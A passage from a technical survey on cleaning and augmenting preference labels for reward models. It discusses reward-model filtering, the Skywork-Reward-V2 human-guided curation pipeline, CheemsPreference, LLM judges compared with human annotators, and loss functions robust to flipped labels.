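Liu and colleagues trained two base models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, separately on the selected pairs, the full 378,000 pairs and Preference 700K. The table shows the resulting models' RewardBench scores.

| Model and training pairs | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 700,000 | 86.9% | 98.0% | 67.3% | 89.4% | 93.0% |
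| 8B, 378,000 | 91.8% | 94.6% | 84.5% | 91.5% | 96.5% |
| 8B, 80,000 | 92.5% | 95.8% | 87.3% | 90.6% | 96.2% |
| 27B, 700,000 | 88.1% | 97.5% | 71.7% | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| 27B, 378,000 | 92.6% | 94.4% | 87.5% | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| 27B, 80,000 | 93.8% | 95.8% | 91.4% | 92.0% | 96.1% |

Most of the improvement, 4.9 points for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger, came from replacing Preference 700K with the 378,000 pairs, before the main selection. The two sets come from almost entirely different sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either size or quality, although the paper summarises the result as "quality over quantity". Chat Hard accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement. It tests whether a model can recognise misleading responses, which OffsetBias also trains it to do.

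Selecting 80,000 of the 378,000 pairs added only 0.7 and 1.2 points. Even these gains may come from rebalancing, because OffsetBias's share rose from about 2% to 10% as the Magpie datasets shrank. Training on 80,000 pairs drawn at random from the 378,000 would have helped separate these effects. The experiment does show that the smaller set worked at least as well on this benchmark with about a fifth of the training computation, since the team made two passes over each set.

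The first selection also discarded useful data. Liu and colleagues later inspected the dataset by hand, filtered it again with several language models, and reached 94.9% and 96.3% on RewardBench with 66,000 pairs. Adding 20,000 Magpie pairs they had previously rejected raised the scores to 95.5% and 96.8%. They held these models back for further testing and said it was unclear whether the high scores reflected better reward signals or overfitting to the benchmark.

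### UltraMix and the audit of five datasets

Djuhera and colleagues applied similar filters to five public datasets that developers use for DPO. The largest, TuluDPO, is a mixture of about 273,000 pairs that overlaps heavily with UltraFeedback. The others are UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, a smaller mixture called ORPO, and Code-Preference-Pairs, whose rejected responses are programs with deliberately inserted bugs.

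The team scored every pair with FsfairX, the Bradley-Terry reward model that Dong and colleagues built. In four of the datasets, FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The share was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because a bug is easier to recognise than a slightly less helpful answer.

FsfairX makes mistakes too, so the number of disagreements doesn't equal the number of wrong labels. If it ranks 90% of pairs correctly and its errors are unrelated to the label errors, 75% agreement implies that about 19% of labels are wrong. If it ranks 80% correctly, about 8% are wrong. FsfairX's training data included UltraFeedback, so its agreement with UltraFeedback and TuluDPO is probably too high, although Djuhera and colleagues call it independent. They also compared it with a Skywork reward model on two of the datasets and found similar distributions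 of reward gaps, but this doesn't show that the two models rejected the same labels.

To build a new mixture, UltraMix, the team first kept pairs with a good or excellent prompt, more than trivial difficulty, and a chosen response that FsfairX scored higher than the rejected one. They then removed pairs whose chosen response scored in the bottom quarter of its dataset, or in the bottom 80% for the code dataset. Removing duplicate prompts left 170,000 pairs.

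This first version was slightly better than TuluDPO on average but worse at coding and following instructions, because the filters had removed too many information-seeking and reasoning prompts. The team added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with prompts of only average quality. The table shows average scores on 14 benchmarks, including scores for versions that omit some of the filters.

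| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO, 273,000 pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |
| Reward-model check only | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| Prompt-quality filter only | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| All filters except the reward-model check | 52.9 | 58.8 |

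The final mixture, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beat it on all eight base models tested. But the policies were trained directly with DPO, without a reward model, and most of the benchmarks measure knowledge, reasoning and coding, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well a reward model trained on UltraMix would judge responses.

The final improvement also can't be attributed solely to the last 3,000 pairs, because the published breakdown by source implies that TuluDPO's contribution grew by about 12,000 pairs in that step while UltraFeedback's shrank by about 9,000. Repeated deduplication may have replaced one dataset's version of a prompt with the other's.

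Dropping the pairs whose labels didn't match the FsfairX reward model's ranking raised the average score for all five datasets and both models, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, when each dataset was filtered separately. The same check did badly as the only filter on the combined data, probably because it also changed the mix of subjects. Llama scored 13.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the filtered combined data, compared with 22.7 with TuluDPO. A developer who filters labels therefore needs to check the balance of subjects afterwards.

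### Cleaning by cause

A disputed label can be a mistake, a matter of taste or a forced choice between two bad answers, and each needs a different fix. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to fix disputed labels in HH-RLHF according to their cause.

Eight public reward models voted on every pair. All eight matched the label in 37% of pairs, four to seven in another 37%, one to three in 19%, and none in 7%. In one pair where none matched the label, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests asking the dog, while the rejected one recommends a bed and toys.

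The researchers then drew 40 pairs from each of the four groups. Three annotators judged each pair, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad", and explained their reasoning. The researchers used these explanations to identify six causes of unreliable labels.

| Cause | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling mistake | The user wants ideas for dates besides board games, and the chosen response offers only board games | Flip |
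| Subjective question | One response recommends Legoland near San Diego, the other shopping | Keep |
| Different criteria | One response asks follow-up questions about laundry, the other gives advice | Keep |
| Different thresholds | Two weak answers about meeting people, one of which some annotators find acceptable | Keep |
| Both responses harmful | Both explain how to cheat in an exam | Drop |
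| Both responses false or irrelevant | Both ignore the question | Drop |

There are too many pairs to read individually, so the cleaning method uses the reward models' votes to infer the likely problem with a pair. It flips every label that all eight models rejected, because mistakes were most common among those labels. It drops pairs with one to three votes from the harmlessness part of the dataset, where both responses were often bad. These pairs make up about 8% of HH-RLHF. The method leaves all other pairs unchanged.

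The votes are only a rough guide to why a label was rejected. Even when the vote against a label was unanimous and the new annotators also rejected it, the label was a clear mistake only 64% of the time. Other causes included subjective questions and pairs with two harmful responses, and the method flips those labels too.

Yeh and colleagues trained a policy on the cleaned data with DPO. GPT-4o judged its responses at least as good as those of a policy trained on the original data for 77 of 100 prompts. Ties count in its favour, so two equally good policies would score above 50. A separate reward model scored the policy's responses 7.32 on average, compared with 5.30 for the policy trained on the original data. But flipping every label with fewer than four votes gave 7.40, and dropping those pairs gave 7.14. The cleaning clearly changed the policy, but the experiment doesn't show that knowing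 the causes gave better results than a simpler rule.

### Filters that keep what they already agree with

The main objection to all of these methods is that a filter trained on similar data shares the errors it is supposed to find. In the earlier example, 10% of labels are wrong on four fifths of the pairs and 60% on the rest, so a reward model trained on them ranks the last fifth backwards. If a developer drops every pair whose label conflicts with the model's ranking, the wrong labels on the first four fifths disappear, but on the last fifth the filter deletes the 40% of labels that are right and keeps the 60% that are wrong.

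Cleaning lowers the overall error rate from 20% to 14%, but every remaining label on the last fifth is now wrong. Before cleaning, the correct labels there limited the reversed reward gap to about −0.4, and without them the gap has no limit.

A committee avoids this only if its members make different mistakes. If six reward models each misjudge 20% of pairs independently, a majority of them rejects a correct label 1.7% of the time, compared with 20% if they all make the same mistakes. Public reward models often share base models and training data, and at least one member of the eight-model committee had been trained on HH-RLHF itself.

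The same circularity can affect the tests. Yeh and colleagues report that a model trained on the original HH-RLHF predicted 72% of its test labels, while one trained on the cleaned version predicted 83% of the labels in a test set that was also cleaned. Flipping or dropping the labels that reward models reject makes the test labels easier for similar models to predict, whether or not the labels become more accurate. Yeh and Li acknowledge that their own benchmark can't count the correct labels a filter wrongly rejects, because the datasets have no verified labels to compare with.

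The human check in *Skywork-Reward-V2* tests the objection most directly. People agreed with 69% of the labels that the first-generation Skywork model kept and 86% of those that the two later models kept. The later models also did better on the labels they flipped. The objection therefore applies more to some filters than to others, and a developer can find out which by having people judge a sample. These percentages are averages, so they could hide a small group of pairs on which the better filter is consistently wrong.

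Filtering can remove hard pairs that may be useful for training. Djuhera and colleagues compared two filters on HelpSteer3. Dropping only the pairs where FsfairX disagreed with the dataset's ranking raised Llama's average benchmark score from 51.5 to 52.3, while keeping only the 40% of pairs with the widest reward gaps lowered it to 50.5. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction-following performance "plummets" when the 90% of pairs with the narrowest score differences are discarded. The paper infers that training needs some harder pairs, although the loss of so much data could also explain the drop. Both results fit the earlier finding that the pairs with the greatest preference strength were not the best training set.

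Filtering out labels that contradict a reward model's predictions can also remove minority preferences, because both minority preferences and mistakes differ from the majority preferences the model reflects. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does the reverse to train a reward model for a cultural minority. It keeps only the minority's labels that contradict a global reward model's predictions, which make up between a third and a half of the data.

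Developers can therefore use disagreement with a reward model to choose which labels to examine, but not to decide which ones are wrong. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking annotators to recheck the labels that every reward model rejects, about 7% of HH-RLHF, and assigning extra annotators to pairs on which the models disagree with one another. This costs far less than relabelling the whole dataset, and it lets people keep an unusual label when they see a good reason for it.

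## Extending human-verified labels with automatic ones

Rechecking every label in a large preference mixture by hand is too expensive, and relabeling everything with a model copies the model's mistakes into the data. As a compromise, people can verify a small gold set, which then guides the LLM judges and reward models that label the rest. The largest published attempt is *Skywork-Reward-V2*, whose team started with 40 million public pairs and kept 26 million to train eight reward models. A version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

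### The gold set

The pairs came from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of them contain text written by language models. After removing duplicates, the team split the pool between two stages. The first involved people and covered up to a million pairs, including all those that people had originally labelled. The second handled the rest automatically.

For each first-stage pair, language models wrote five notes: the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, what qualities a good response should have, and a guideline for judging that pair. When people checked the notes on 500 pairs, they accepted 96% of the task types, 91% of the controversy ratings and 87% of the objectivity labels. They rated the guidelines 4.0 out of 5 on average.

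Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, then judged pairs using these notes. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult AI assistants such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but had to make the final decision themselves. They discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. Each judgment took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. At 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week for about nine months, the team would have made roughly 100,000, equal to about 0.4% of the final training set.

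### Finding pairs like those the model gets wrong

The first stage ran for eight rounds. In each round, the team trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs that LLM judges had labelled (the silver set) and tested it on the gold set. For each gold pair, they calculated p, the probability that the reward model assigns to the human label. This determines k, the number of similar pairs to fetch from the unverified pool:

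k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5,

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5.

Suppose the gold set contains the question about the South African president, with the Ramaphosa answer marked as chosen, but the reward model scores the Zuma answer 0.8 points higher. Then p is σ(−0.8), or 0.31, so k is 8. The system turns the prompt and its five notes into a numerical representation and fetches the eight unverified pairs whose representations are closest. One of them might be about who the British prime minister is.

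To help label that new pair, a second search finds up to eight similar pairs in the gold set, perhaps including the South African one, and adds them with their human labels to the LLM judges' prompt. An example in which people rejected an outdated name makes a judge more likely to check whether the name in the new pair is current. Several language models each judge the pair several times, with the two responses in random order. The system combines each model's answers into a verdict, then combines the models' verdicts into the silver label.

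After another round of training, the reward model might score the Ramaphosa answer 1 point higher than the Zuma answer. Then p is 0.73 and the pair brings in three new pairs. With a gap of 3 points, it brings in one. Because the formula rounds up, k practically never reaches zero, so even gold pairs that the model already ranks confidently and correctly bring in one pair each. If the model misranks 20% of the gold pairs and is very confident about the rest, two thirds of the fetched pairs will resemble the ones it misranks.

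The search can only find weaknesses that the gold set reveals. The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs, so the reward model could be systematically wrong about matters of taste, and few gold pairs would expose the fault.

### Filtering the remaining pairs

The second stage uses no new human labels. It uses two reward models: the best one from the first stage, which was trained mainly on silver labels, and a gold reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. The system keeps a pair if its original label matches the gold model's preference and also matches that of either the best first-stage model or the LLM judges.

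To save money, the system uses the LLM judges only when the best first-stage model disagrees with the label. The model counts as agreeing if it scores the chosen response higher, even by only 0.01. Suppose a pair about the capital of Australia has "Sydney" as the chosen answer and "Canberra" as the rejected one. If the gold model scores "Canberra" higher, the pair goes into the discard pile regardless of the other models' scores. The team later flipped labels in that pile and used the flipped pairs to train an experimental version of its largest reward model.

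In the human check described earlier, this filter did far better than a first-generation Skywork model. Most of the improvement came from the verified data rather than from using two models. The gold model alone reached 84% agreement on kept labels and 88% on flipped ones, close to the full filter's 86% and 92%, while combining two first-generation models reached only 71% and 60%. The checkers probably applied the same standard as the gold set's labellers, which would favour the gold model. If the 86% figure holds for the whole dataset, people would still dispute about 3.6 million of the 26 million labels.

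### Tests with and without human labels

The team first showed that quantity alone doesn't help. Using an early version of the mixture with 16 million pairs, they added 12 million uncurated pairs to the training data. The resulting reward model was no better than the seed model, which they had trained on the small starting dataset. In another experiment, a model trained on nearly all the popular public preference datasets combined averaged 68.9% on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4% from the best single dataset.

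They then tested the parts of the pipeline in one early round, because repeating all eight rounds for every variant would have taken too long. Each variant started with the seed data and added a random sample of unverified pairs, filtered in different ways. Filtering by LLM judges alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Filtering by people improved it by 2.3 points over the seed model, and giving the LLM judges similar gold examples improved it by 0.9 points over plain LLM labelling.

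A separate test varied the resources available to the annotators. The same people labelled three sets of pairs with a similar mix of tasks, objectivity and controversy.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over seed model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus the LLM-written notes | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

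Before the test, the team trained a reward model on each of the three sets, and their scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from plain human labels could therefore be chance, and the extra 0.7 points from the notes barely exceeds that difference. The gain from the full protocol is much less likely to be chance, although the paper gives no error bars.

The 3.2 points equal the sum of the 2.3 and 0.9 in the previous test, and the team left every other part of its method unchanged. The second test therefore probably included LLM judges that learned from the human examples. If so, plain human labels helped barely more than no human labels. The benefit came from people who checked the facts with good tools, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that human curation is crucial.

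A table in the appendix compares the methods' average scores over all eight rounds, with and without adding flipped pairs back to the training data. In the automatic version, a reward model and LLM judges filtered the same data without any human examples.

| Round | No curation | Automatic | Automatic, with flips | Human-guided | Human-guided, with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 70.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
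| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

This is the best evidence for human guidance, because the gap between the human-guided and automatic versions grew well beyond the usual variation between runs. The team puts the gap at 8 to 9 points, but that includes the flipped pairs, and without them it is 4.8 points. Flipping added 4 points to the human-guided version and almost nothing to the automatic one, as expected if only the guided filter finds labels that are nearly all wrong.

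The automatic version may also have had indirect human help, because it seems to have used reward models from the main pipeline, which were trained on human-guided labels. A fully automatic pipeline might have done worse. On the other hand, the team used the same public benchmarks throughout, and its final models show signs of overfitting to some of them.

The team also concludes that about 290,000 curated pairs are enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. They got this number by checking the score after 1.8% of a training run on the curated mixture. But those pairs had already passed through the whole pipeline. A developer who curated only 290,000 pairs would have a smaller gold set and weaker filters, and might not get labels of the same quality.

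The paper's example budget has a similar problem. It allots $50,000 for 50,000 gold labels at $0.50 each, 500,000 silver labels at $0.05 each, and a second stage covering several million pairs at $0.01 each. The gold and silver labels alone use up the whole budget.

### How human are the human labels?

To compare labelling methods, the team relabelled the gold set in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels. The last two columns convert 100 labels into an equivalent number of error-free ones, using the earlier formula and assuming the original labels are right.

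| Method | Agreement, objective pairs | Agreement, subjective pairs | Value of 100 objective labels | Value of 100 subjective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges alone | 75% | 63% | 25 | 7 |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% | 38 | 27 |
| LLM judges and human curation | 87% | 77% | 55 | 29 |
| The same, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% | 74 | 46 |

If these values are right, combined labels are much better than either kind alone, and automatic labels are especially poor for subjective pairs. But the original labels came from people who used AI tools, so the test favours methods that combine people and AI. When unaided people disagreed with an objective label, they may have made a mistake that a search would have prevented, or the original annotator may have accepted an AI tool's mistake. Retrieved examples also come from the gold set, so a very similar pair in the judge's prompt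 could reveal the answer.

To save time on objective pairs, the team had language models mark responses as correct or incorrect in advance. Annotators still read the responses and made the final choice, but someone in a hurry could accept the mark. The team considers language models more reliable than its annotators for mathematics and code, so the marks may have made the labels more accurate. Because language models helped produce both sets of labels, the experiments compare cheap automatic labels with carefully checked ones, more than machine labels with human ones.

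AI also influenced the subjective labels. Annotators applied a guideline that a language model had written for each pair, whereas most annotation projects ask people for their own preference. The team acknowledges that this makes labels more consistent but gives less weight to minority preferences. The models saw the chosen and rejected responses when they wrote the guidelines. If they could tell which response was labeled as chosen, some guidelines may have justified a wrong label instead of helping annotators notice it.

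### Results outside the benchmarks

The Skywork team also used its reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. The table shows the policies' average scores on four benchmarks.

| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen 2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| First generation, 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| First generation, 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Second generation, 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
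| Second generation, 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The two 8B reward models are both Llama models, so most of the difference between them (9.3 and 6.4 points) probably comes from the data. Training with the older one left the Llama policy worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. These policy results are more convincing than another reward-model benchmark, but LLM judges score all four tests and also labelled most of the training data, so the policies may have learned to write answers that such judges score highly.

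On a private set of pairs, the new 8B reward model agreed with people's choices 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This supports the claim that the model learned the annotators' standard. Annotators from another project with different guidelines might agree with it less.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), an independent project on choosing which responses to compare, tested the 8B Skywork model as a source of labels. The model scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the project's LLM judge, Qwen3 235B. But in early experiments, using the Skywork model's scores as labels made the fine-tuned policies significantly worse, so the team chose the judge. The team trained those policies with DPO, so this doesn't contradict the Skywork team's reinforcement-learning results, but it does show that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee useful labels.

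Results with other base models ease the earlier concern that Llama had been trained on some of the test material. When the team trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on the curated mixture, it averaged 82.8%, about 9 points above the previous leader, a 70-billion-parameter model. Contamination specific to Llama can't explain that gain, although overlap between the preference data and the benchmarks still could.

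No independent team appears to have repeated the whole pipeline, which would be difficult without the unreleased training data.

### CheemsPreference, a simpler version in Chinese

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, also extended human labels with automatic ones, but they used the human labels only to filter the automatic ones. They began with prompts from Chinese users and about five responses to each from various models. People ranked the responses to 3,260 prompts, which gave 37,618 pairs, and GPT-4o compared the responses to 27,861 prompts, which gave 332,370 pairs. The combined dataset is called CheemsPreference.

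GPT-4o sometimes gave circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. To remove these contradictions, the researchers trained a reward model on the human pairs and kept only the GPT-4o labels that matched its scores. If that model scores A at 0.4, B at −0.1 and C at −0.5, the filter deletes the preference for C over A. Because each response has a single score, the remaining labels can't form a circle. The filter also deletes other labels that conflict with the reward model's scores, including some correct ones.

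The researchers also reduced length bias. They sorted the pairs by whether the longer or the shorter response had won, then removed pairs from the larger group until the two were balanced.

To test the result, the researchers built CheemsBench, a benchmark with human labels for five responses to each of 2,492 prompts. About half the prompts come from public datasets, and the rest are instructions from users. For each prompt, annotators compared the responses in five overlapping groups of three. If the annotators' preferences formed a cycle, the researchers treated the responses in it as equally good.

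Twenty-nine full-time annotators, all with degrees, each labelled only about 40 three-way comparisons a day. Two people judged each prompt independently and discussed any disagreements, and reviewers later checked samples of 30%. This process gives more weight to consensus than the Skywork protocol does, since annotators had to settle differences by applying the guidelines rather than their own taste.

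Wen and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on different parts of the data:

| Training data | RewardBench | CheemsBench, public prompts | CheemsBench, user instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 89.7% | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o labels, unfiltered | 82.2% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o labels, balanced for length | 86.5% | 79.0% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o labels, filtered by the reward model | 90.9% | 83.7% | 82.1% |
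| GPT-4o labels, filtered and balanced | 91.7% | 83.7% | 82.6% |
| Human labels plus filtered and balanced GPT-4o labels | 91.9% | 85.7% | 83.2% |

A reward model trained on the human-labelled pairs scored about 8 points higher on both CheemsBench and RewardBench than one trained on almost nine times as many unfiltered GPT-4o pairs. CheemsBench favours the human pairs because its labels come from the same annotation process, but their advantage was just as large on RewardBench, which has English prompts and different labelling rules. Filtering the GPT-4o labels with the human-trained reward model closed most of the gap on CheemsBench and put the GPT-4o pairs ahead on RewardBench.

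Adding the automatic labels to the human ones made much less difference. It raised CheemsBench accuracy by 0.5 and 0.9 points. These gains could easily be chance, since the researchers report a single run and each figure has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The 2.2-point gain on RewardBench is more convincing. The automatic pairs probably helped by covering more kinds of prompts, since filtering had already made their labels resemble the human ones.

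Wen and colleagues also compared human and GPT-4o labels for the benchmark itself. Human choices conflicted with the final ranking in 20% to 22% of cases, and GPT-4o's in 26% to 32%. GPT-4o tended to choose the response shown second, while people showed no clear preference for position. Both tended to favour somewhat longer responses, but people preferred the shorter one when the difference in length was large.

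The human labels also made the benchmark more useful. When the researchers used 26 reward models to pick the best of 32 responses, benchmark scores based on human labels predicted the results better than scores based on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses. This held even on the two tests where GPT-4o was the judge, so the advantage can't come only from a standard that the human annotators shared.

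### Do newer judges still need human examples?

GPT-4o is now an old model. The early rounds of the Skywork pipeline used it along with other models of its time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and only the final rounds added stronger judges that could search the web. The 0.1-point gain from automatic filtering comes from the first round, so it is weak evidence about judges in late 2026.

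The Skywork team's results suggest that the judges improved. All the judges used in the project, combined, averaged 86.0% on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the main 8B reward model. The combined judges scored 6 to 8 points higher than that model on the two tests of correctness and slightly lower on the others. The team couldn't afford to label the whole dataset with the latest reasoning models, and left open whether fully automatic labelling with them would work.

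Nobody appears to have repeated the first-round test with 2026 judges, but there is some related evidence. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) notes that strong judges often agree with people on standard benchmarks as closely as people agree with one another. If that were true on every task, human examples would add little.

That comparison can make the judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of judges for code summaries and descriptions of code changes, finds that judges often appear to match or surpass people when researchers compare them with pooled human labels on items where people disagree. A simple calculation shows one reason. Suppose that each person and the judge are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two people then agree on 68% of pairs. A majority of three people is right 90% of the time, so the judge agrees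 with that majority on 74% of pairs and appears to surpass people, even though it is only as accurate as one person.

Newer judges still do poorly on some kinds of preference. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests whether they can predict people's choices between AI responses that contain advertising, including ties. The best judges without special training, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were right only about half the time. A majority vote of eight such judges did worse than an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on human preferences. The judges' votes weren't independent, so adding more couldn't replace human labels.

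Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) test human examples most directly in *PrivacyAlign*. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on how AI agents handle private information, such as a person's medical history when writing an email. Annotators compared two responses to the same request, marked whether each leaked sensitive details or omitted relevant ones, and explained their choice.

The researchers carefully labelled 30 of these requests themselves and asked four LLM judges to label the 60 responses. In one condition, the judges saw no human annotations. In another, they saw what annotators had written about the other response to the same request. The table shows the judges' agreement with the researchers' labels, measured by Cohen's kappa.

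| Judge | Leaks, no annotations | Leaks, with annotations | Omissions, no annotations | Omissions, with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The human annotations helped every judge recognise leaks and helped the two larger judges recognise omissions. With only 60 responses, each kappa has a standard error of about 0.1, so the consistent direction of the differences is stronger evidence than any single difference. Even without annotations, GPT-5.5 agreed with the researchers' labels on leaks nearly as well as the annotators' majority vote did (0.59 against 0.62). Human examples may therefore add less as judges improve, at least where the judges already share people's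 standards.

The annotations also made the judges agree more. On leaks, average kappa between pairs of judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71. That alone doesn't show that they were more accurate, since judges that read the same mistaken comment would also agree. The examples concerned the specific request that the judge was assessing, while Skywork's judges saw only similar pairs.

Tamber and colleagues then used the annotations to train small policies by reinforcement learning. In one version, a frozen copy of the starting model scored the responses, with human annotations for the same request in its prompt. In another, the scores came from a reward model they had trained on the annotators' preferences and leak labels. The table shows the share of responses that neither leaked sensitive details nor omitted relevant ones.

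| Policy | Before training | Trained reward model | Judge with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The policies were worse when the same starting models judged them without the annotations, so the human information evidently mattered. The comparison with the trained reward model is less fair because that model was not given the omission labels or the written explanations. Its policies learned to avoid leaks partly by leaving out useful information. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the final scoring with human annotations in their prompts, which may also have favoured the policies trained with judges that had annotations.

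A judge that is given human annotations needs people to have judged responses to every training prompt, with an average of 2.5 annotators each in this case. That is feasible for 1,150 prompts but not for millions. A trained reward model can score responses to new prompts without further human work. Skywork's method, which retrieves examples from similar prompts, falls between the two in how much human work it needs.

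## Training methods that allow for unreliable labels

People disputed about 14% of the labels that remained after Skywork's best filter, so a large training mixture will contain some wrong labels however carefully the developer cleans it. Developers can also change the training so that wrong labels do less damage. Each method for doing this requires an assumption about how common the errors are, which pairs contain them, or which sources they come from.

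### Softened labels and corrected losses

The simplest change is to soften the labels. The developer treats each recorded choice as right with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the assumed flip rate. If h is the reward gap in favour of the recorded choice, then

softened loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(h) − ε log σ(−h).

With ε = 0.2, this loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, so training won't widen the gap past that point, even if the model memorises a wrong label. But random flips already shrink the gap, and softening the labels shrinks it further.

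Two other losses do undo it if ε is right. The noise-aware loss puts the flip rate inside the predicted probability:

noise-aware loss = −log[(1 − ε) σ(h) + ε σ(−h)].

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a loss whose average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on correct labels:

unbiased loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(h) + ε log σ(−h)] / (1 − 2ε).

They developed it for DPO but note that it also works for reward models.

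In the South African president example, suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points higher, but the annotator chose the Zuma answer by mistake, so h is −2. The table shows what each loss does with ε = 0.2. The "push" is how strongly the label moves the gap towards the recorded choice, and the last column shows the gap learned from many similar pairs with a true gap of 2 and 20% flips.

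| Loss | Loss on the wrong label | Push from the wrong label | Push from a right label | Gap learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Softened | 1.73 | 0.68 | −0.08 | 0.56 |
| Noise-aware | 1.30 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 2.00 |
| Unbiased | 2.79 | 1.21 | 0.45 | 2.00 |

The wrong label pushes the gap harder under the unbiased loss than under the ordinary one. The correction works only over many labels. If 20 of 100 such labels are wrong, the 80 right ones push the gap up by a total of 36.2 and the 20 wrong ones push it down by 24.3. The net upward push of 11.9 is what 100 correct labels would give under the ordinary loss.

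That cancellation requires many similar pairs, so it doesn't protect a model that memorises individual labels. Under the unbiased loss, the push never falls below ε / (1 − 2ε), or 0.33 here, so such a model can keep lowering its loss by widening every gap, including those in favour of wrong labels. The noise-aware loss is safer because it treats a label that strongly contradicts the model as a probable mistake.

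Neither loss recovers the information that flipped labels destroy. For a simplified policy, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ε). At a flip rate of ε = 20%, offsetting that growth takes 2.8 times as many pairs, which matches the earlier formula for noisy labels.

A single flip rate also fits a mixture of preference datasets poorly. Suppose, as before, that 4% of HelpSteer's labels and 25% of HH-RLHF's are wrong, and that the developer uses ε = 0.15 for both. On HH-RLHF, the model learns a gap of 1.22 where the true gap is 2. On HelpSteer, the labels favor the better response in such a pair slightly more than 85% of the time. With ε = 0.15, the predicted rate can't exceed 85% at any gap, so the learned gap grows without limit. A separate ε for each source would avoid both errors. Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation,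 but the recorded labels alone provide only weak evidence of the flip rate.

*When Human Preferences Flip* estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped. This allows two things that a loss with one flip rate for the whole dataset can't do: a pair with a probability of one half has no effect on training, and a pair with a higher probability can push the model towards the response that the annotator rejected.

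### A reliability weight for each comparison

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, let the model's own predictions determine how far to trust each label. Every comparison has a weight w between 0 and 1, and

P(recorded choice) = w σ(h) + (1 − w) σ(−h).

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary loss, 0.5 makes the pair irrelevant, and 0 reverses the label. Because the method trains a policy directly, it computes h from how much training has raised the policy's probability of each response, not from a reward model's scores.

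If every label had a free weight, the model could discount any label it failed to predict. Luo and colleagues therefore penalize weights below 1. The penalty for a weight w is λu − u²/(2a), where u = −log w, until u reaches aλ, and it stays at aλ²/2 after that. The initial slope keeps most weights at exactly 1. Because the penalty stops growing, the weight of a label that the model contradicts strongly enough can fall all the way to 0.

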